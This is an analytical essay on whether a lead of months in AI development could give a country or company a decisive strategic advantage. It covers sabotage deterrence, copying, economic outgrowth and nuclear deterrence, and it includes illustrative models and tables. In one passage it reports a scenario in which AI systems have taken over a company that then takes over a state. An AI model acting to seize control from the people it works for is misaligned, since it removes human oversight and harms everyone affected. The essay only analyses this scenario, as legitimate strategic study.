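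Dispersed data centres make the threat harder to carry out. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved version of the model. In the war games its author had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

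Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier training still happens in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and that hardening them would take time and money away from research. Both sides of this dispute can be right about different periods, because sabotage may be easier while development depends on a few large sites, but a leader with enough warning could make it harder by spreading its work out.

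There is therefore a stronger case that sabotage can delay a rival than that it can stop one. CAISI's mid-2026 estimate put the American lead over China at about six months, so an attack that delayed American development by that long could erase the lead. But MIRI's essay argues that the threat of a delay may not deter a state that hopes for lasting dominance, especially if it fears that its rival will achieve it first.

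### When protecting a lead provokes a rival

This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can see a project and disrupt it, so a leader's security weakens it. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might not want companies to reach the highest level of security, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend, like Mazarr, making the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little.

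Resilience looks better for a leader that wants to keep its lead, because it makes the leader harder to copy or sabotage. But while the leader is building that resilience, a follower that sees copying and disruption becoming impossible may decide to act while it still can. Resilience would therefore be less provocative if the leader built it before it was far ahead.

A lead can provoke a rival even if it would never bring real dominance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that a rival's reaction depends on how threatening American AI looks to other governments. They suggest that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it wouldn't use AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example by writing respect for national sovereignty into the rules its models follow.

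Such promises are hard to believe because an aggressive government could make them too, then break them once nobody could punish it. A sincere government could also change its mind or lose power. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible or whether the United States wants it. They add that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. By the same reasoning, a rival that thought the gap was about to pass a tipping point would need a permanent promise.

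Anthropic hopes that a large American lead would make talks with China about AI safety more productive. It might, if China saw the lead as temporary or as no threat to its survival. But Anthropic also quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by comparing China to someone sharpening swords while facing a Gatling gun. If Chinese leaders came to share that view, a larger lead could give them a reason to negotiate, or to attack before it grew further.

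## When a lead of months becomes decisive

Whether China would have good reason to fear an American lead of several months depends on what the United States could do with it before China caught up. The argument that such a lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage has five steps:

1. One developer or country is ahead when AI progress starts to accelerate.
2. Acceleration turns its time lead into a large capability gap.
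3. The follower can't copy fast enough to close the gap.
4. The leader turns its better AI into economic or military power before the follower has AI that is as good.
5. Rivals can't stop the leader in the meantime.

The steps are connected, since a wide gap makes the leader harder to copy and to stop. But the argument fails if any step is false.

### Where the argument could fail

The company that leads when AI progress accelerates may not be far ahead. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart at the end of 2025, so today's leader may lose its position before progress accelerates. The American lead over China has been steadier, at around six months by CAISI's mid-2026 estimate.

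A capability gap also need not be decisive. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI to the stealth bomber rather than the nuclear bomb, because a country two years behind still has AI, only slightly worse. The essay makes an exception for a hard takeoff. The comparison works well at today's pace, but if progress were ten times as fast, even a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of today's progress.

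Followers could close the gap by copying the leader before it can use its lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo argues that nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution, when a 30-year lead might have been enough, because spies and imitators had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. A company that keeps its ideas secret for a few months gives others much less opportunity to copy it. This argument is good if people do the copying, but weaker if the follower has capable AI of its own.

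Even a leader that nobody can copy needs time to turn better AI into power that the follower can't undo by getting equally good AI later. This conversion time depends on the method. Finding and exploiting flaws in a rival's software might take weeks, while building factories or satellites takes months or years.

Finally, rivals could form a coalition to counterbalance the leader. Replying in 2019 to people who expected this, Kokotajlo argued that the second to tenth most powerful countries could always unite against the most powerful one, but usually don't. He also thought a coalition that included much of the world economy would leak its discoveries to the leader, while a single company could protect its own. This difference matters less if the coalition controls something the leader has to buy, such as chips.

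### Two tests

A lead of τ months has to pass two tests to be decisive. Let v be the pace of progress as a multiple of today's pace. If the follower takes the same path as the leader and copies nothing, the capability gap, measured in months of progress at today's pace, is v × τ. Let Δ* be the gap that dominance requires, on the same scale, and T_c the conversion time. The lead is decisive only if

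v × τ > Δ* and τ > T_c

The second condition holds because the follower reaches each capability τ months after the leader. If the leader has not finished using a capability by then, the follower can use it too.

The table gives illustrations, not estimates. All figures are in months.

| Time lead | Gap at today's pace | Gap at 3 times the pace | Gap at 10 times the pace | Time to spare if conversion takes 3 months | Time to spare if conversion takes 12 months |
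|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 too few | 11 too few |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 30 | 0 | 9 too few |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 60 | 3 | 6 too few |
| 12 | 12 | 36 | 120 | 9 | 0 |

If dominance requires a gap of 24 months of progress at today's pace and conversion takes three months, a six-month lead is decisive at ten times today's pace but not at three times. A 12-month lead is decisive at either pace. If conversion takes 12 months, none of the leads is decisive at any pace, because none is longer than 12 months.

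Acceleration makes the first test easier to pass, but it makes the second easier only if conversion also speeds up. Part of the conversion probably would speed up. If half of a 12-month conversion went ten times as fast and the other half, which might include pouring concrete and testing weapons, took as long as before, the whole would take 6.6 months, so a six-month lead would still be slightly too short.

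Nobody knows how large Δ* is. Kokotajlo has suggested that a 20-year lead in military technology was arguably decisive over the past century. If dominance required 20 years of AI progress at today's pace, no lead in the table would be large enough, and a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were 40 times as fast as today's. But a year of AI progress may matter more than a year of progress in ships and aircraft did. A lead equal to two years of tenfold annual growth would give the leader a hundred times as much effective compute as the follower. No historical case shows how much an advantage that large would help in a war.

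The table also assumes that the faster pace lasts. In the earlier example of a four-month burst, a three-month lead keeps the gap above 24 months for only about seven weeks. A six-month lead keeps it there for five and a half months, long enough for a three-month conversion.

If the follower copies, the time lead can shrink. In the Nelson-Phelps example, a sixfold acceleration cut it from 6.6 months to 3. A leader that needed four months to use its advantage would have had enough time before the acceleration, but not after.

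### Being overtaken for a while

A follower can also pass the leader without gaining a decisive advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly carries on. The follower passes the leader after 12 months, but the leader restarts after its pause and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody left to copy and must rely on its own research, which runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace.

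The follower in this example is ahead for at least two years, so it has plenty of time to use its lead, but its lead may be too small. Gan concludes that overtaking matters in this case only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side reaches the final milestone. If the prize goes to whoever reaches that milestone first, the follower's secret programme doesn't win it.

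For two equally capable countries, Gan instead supposes that a secret programme becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as normally takes 12 months. This takes 12 months if the programme begins at the start of a pause, but only 3.9 months if it begins two years later, because both countries have kept adding chips.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson looks for a way that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He offers two arguments, one about growth and one about unclaimed resources, and calls his conclusions tentative.

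His argument about growth starts from the fact that economies now grow roughly exponentially. He expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour, and labour into more output. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y, which gives the hyperbola

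Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The larger economy grows faster, so its share of world output rises. To illustrate, let one bloc start with 60% of world output and grow at 10% a year, and let the other start with 40% and grow at 6.7%. After nine years the larger bloc has 86% of world output, and less than a year later it has 98%. By then its output doubles in under three weeks. Davidson thinks both mental labour and physical infrastructure might eventually double in weeks, but most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

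Trade is the first complication. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States could also pass half alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, so the comparison makes sense only if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third of theirs to 2.7 times as much.

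No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on firms in several countries, and Davidson imagines that cutting off trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could use the threat of cutting off trade to negotiate better terms. It could also gradually separate its economy from the rest of the world's. But this assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost only half, the two would produce the same amount.

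Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A government can hardly stop foreigners from buying a robot and taking it apart, and it would also have to block sales that its own companies want to make. Much of the new industry might be outside the leader's country, because most factories and workers are. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to build robots with German machines. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profits.

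Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in one country might also do it. Members of a winning bloc would have to worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest, since 51 people who have outgrown 49 could split again into 26 and 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a single national government could prevent this.

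He also argues that resources in space could make a lead decisive. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would be far richer than everyone else. It isn't clear that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources, especially if others saw what was at stake. But claiming them could make a temporary lead permanent. A leader with 90% of world output would normally lose that position once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. If it had taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the others could not draw level just by matching its technology.

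### How many doublings the leader needs

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital (such as factories, machines and buildings) than everyone else before it lost that monopoly. He puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

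The table uses the same calculation to estimate roughly how long a country would take to hold more capital than the rest of the world combined, depending on its starting share. The figures are illustrative, and they favour the leader by assuming that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow.

| Leader's starting share of physical capital | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
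|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 19 months | 4.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 5% | 4.2 | 51 months | 13 months | 4.2 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 80 months | 20 months | 6.6 months |
| 0.25% (a company with $1 trillion) | 8.6 | 104 months | 26 months | 8.6 months |

Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI. At that speed, a six-month lead wouldn't be decisive even for a country that starts with a quarter of the world's capital. If capital doubled every three months, the same lead would be decisive for that country, but not for one that starts with a much smaller share.

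Neither side would have to wait for the whole old economy to double, though, because houses and roads do little to build robots. The relevant measure is each side's share of the capital that is useful for further growth. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion were useful in this way, but all of the company's $1 trillion were, the company would need 5.3 doublings instead of 8.6.

Davidson later raised his estimate of a company's chances, though he still thought it would probably fail. He had originally counted a company's lead from AGI, but the leading company keeps improving its AI until its software explosion ends, and only after that can others get AI that is about as good. By then, its number of robots might be doubling much faster than once a year.

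### A small country with a six-month lead

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how much effort outgrowing the world would take. He argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could do it with a six-month lead, if takeoff went as fast as in *AI 2027* and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

He first imagined that Israel was six months ahead with 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped this version because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with so many more chips. In the version he defended, Israel has superintelligence and the United States needs six more months to get it, for whatever reason. So the example doesn't show how a small country could keep a six-month lead, only what it might do with one.

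Israel would then sell software, drugs and entertainment to the rest of the world and spend the money on raw materials and labour to build advanced robots and factories. While the United States was still converting its factories to make its first robots, Israel would be making far better ones in large numbers, along with weapons. If everything moved 100 times as fast as normal, six months would bring 50 years of military progress. Kokotajlo accepted that Israel would eventually have to turn this lead into control of territory or space, because otherwise the others would catch up.

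Davidson's main reply was that followers might have years to catch up in industry after the software explosion ended. Kokotajlo agreed that followers could catch up if building up industry took that long, but he expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thought that by the time a follower had made up the six months, the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful output.

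Davidson agreed that this would be enough. He explained that half is the dividing line because, once both sides have equally good AI, the side with more capital builds more in the next doubling, learns more from building it, and so improves faster. But he doubted that capital would double in under three months so soon after the software explosion. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could go from designs to working nanotechnology in less than three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

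They also disagreed about how much of the gain the leader would keep. Davidson pointed out that other governments could tax production on their soil, and that a firm like ASML could ask for a large share of the profits or wait for the follower. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could buy ASML, lure away its staff and suppliers, or steal its data. Davidson answered that ASML keeps its most important knowledge on offline machines and in people's heads, and that going to its suppliers would delay the leader by many months. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might use sabotage to keep its monopoly on superintelligence for years, leaving suppliers with no follower to wait for.

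The exchange narrowed the disagreement to a few quantities, most importantly how fast factories and robots can multiply when software stops improving. By the table's numbers, a country with 1% of the world's capital and a six-month lead would need to double its capital in less than a month, several times in a row, which no economy has come close to doing. We would therefore learn more about Kokotajlo's scenario from evidence about how fast automated factories can copy themselves than from further evidence about software.

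### Companies and major powers

Christiano doubted that a single project could dominate in a gradual takeoff, but Kokotajlo's review quotes him as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily". Christiano added that this would tend to happen in less time as progress accelerated.

His objection to companies was economic. A company that hoards its technology gives up the income it could earn by selling it, so it soon has less money for chips than its competitors. And a project with more compute than everyone else combined would account for a large fraction of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo replied that investors can fund a company for years before it makes a profit, but he came to accept that in a fast-growing economy, this year's rich investors might be poor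 by next year's standards.

Companies have since partly avoided this problem by selling access to a model without revealing how they made it, though they still leak some of their knowledge through distillation. Governments avoid the problem more easily by taxing the whole AI economy and spending the money on a secret project.

Kokotajlo also argues that a company does not have to fight a state if it can take one over. He imagines better technology for lobbying and activism, and usually assumes that AI systems have already taken over the company. Taking over a state would avoid Christiano's objection, but it adds a step that has to succeed before rivals catch up or the government intervenes.

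### Nuclear weapons

A country with most of the world's output could still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up anything its government considers vital. He and Nikita Lalwani, who joined him in the interview, argue that AI would bring total dominance only if it removed a rival's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to respond to a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

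A leader could try to destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. AI might help with each. It could combine data from thousands of sensors to find submarines, pick out mobile launchers in satellite images, and find flaws in command networks.

An attack on a country's nuclear forces would have to work almost perfectly, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have only a 60% chance of finding them all. It also could not rehearse the attack against the real targets, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war. Some defences are cheap, such as building decoys, driving launchers faster or playing recordings of submarines underwater. British submarines carry sealed instructions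 from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is less confident that deterrence will last. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. A defender can't keep up if stopping each $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but it can if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles cost as much as before. He thinks that by the mid-2030s a leader in AI could afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

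A hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors is only an example, but even the tenfold fall in military costs that Pimpale considers possible would be hard to achieve. At two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up about half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and components. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this, such as the fact that some parts are expensive mainly because of testing and design, but these reasons don't establish a tenfold fall.

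His route would also be slow. Rivals would see the satellites and interceptors going up and could add missiles, attack the leader's AI projects or demand a treaty. A lead of six months looks far too short for this unless AI speeds up construction as much as design. Cyberattacks and better analysis of intelligence already collected are more worrying in this respect, because they need little construction and a rival might not notice them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess.

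How much certainty an attacker needs is partly a political question. In the traditional theory of deterrence, destroying 90% of a rival's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. But American policy has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who accepted that reasoning might act on a lead that made possible only a far from perfect first strike. However, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union.

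Davidson acknowledged that his essay should have dealt with nuclear weapons. He expects that a country that far outgrew the others would eventually gain the technology to disarm them. Even if it didn't, deterrence mainly protects what a government would risk nuclear war for, such as its own survival. It might do little to protect a country's share of world trade or its claim to resources in space.

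### The pace of institutions

Both the economic and military routes depend on organisations that change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than the technology will. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

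If Kapoor and colleagues are right, conversion times are probably years and a lead of months will rarely be decisive. They also doubt the acceleration, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. But they want to speed up slow institutions, for example by finding faster ways to test drugs, so they don't treat today's delays as fixed.

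Their argument is strongest for methods that need many people to cooperate. An army has to test a new weapon, train its staff and rewrite its plans before relying on it, and Winter-Levy expects this to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. A company that runs its own data centres and a few automated factories has fewer people to persuade, although it still needs suppliers, power and permits.

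Slow institutions can also hurt the follower. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress turns into an advantage and how fast the threatened countries adapt. Some historians argue that the Soviet Union was slow to quiet its submarines during part of the Cold War, which for a while made them easier for the US Navy to track. Suppose an attacker needs one year to deploy a new way to track submarines, and the defender needs two years to install the countermeasure. If both start at the same time, the defender's submarines are exposed for a year even if its AI is just as good. If the defender starts six months later because its AI is six months behind, they are exposed for a year and a half.
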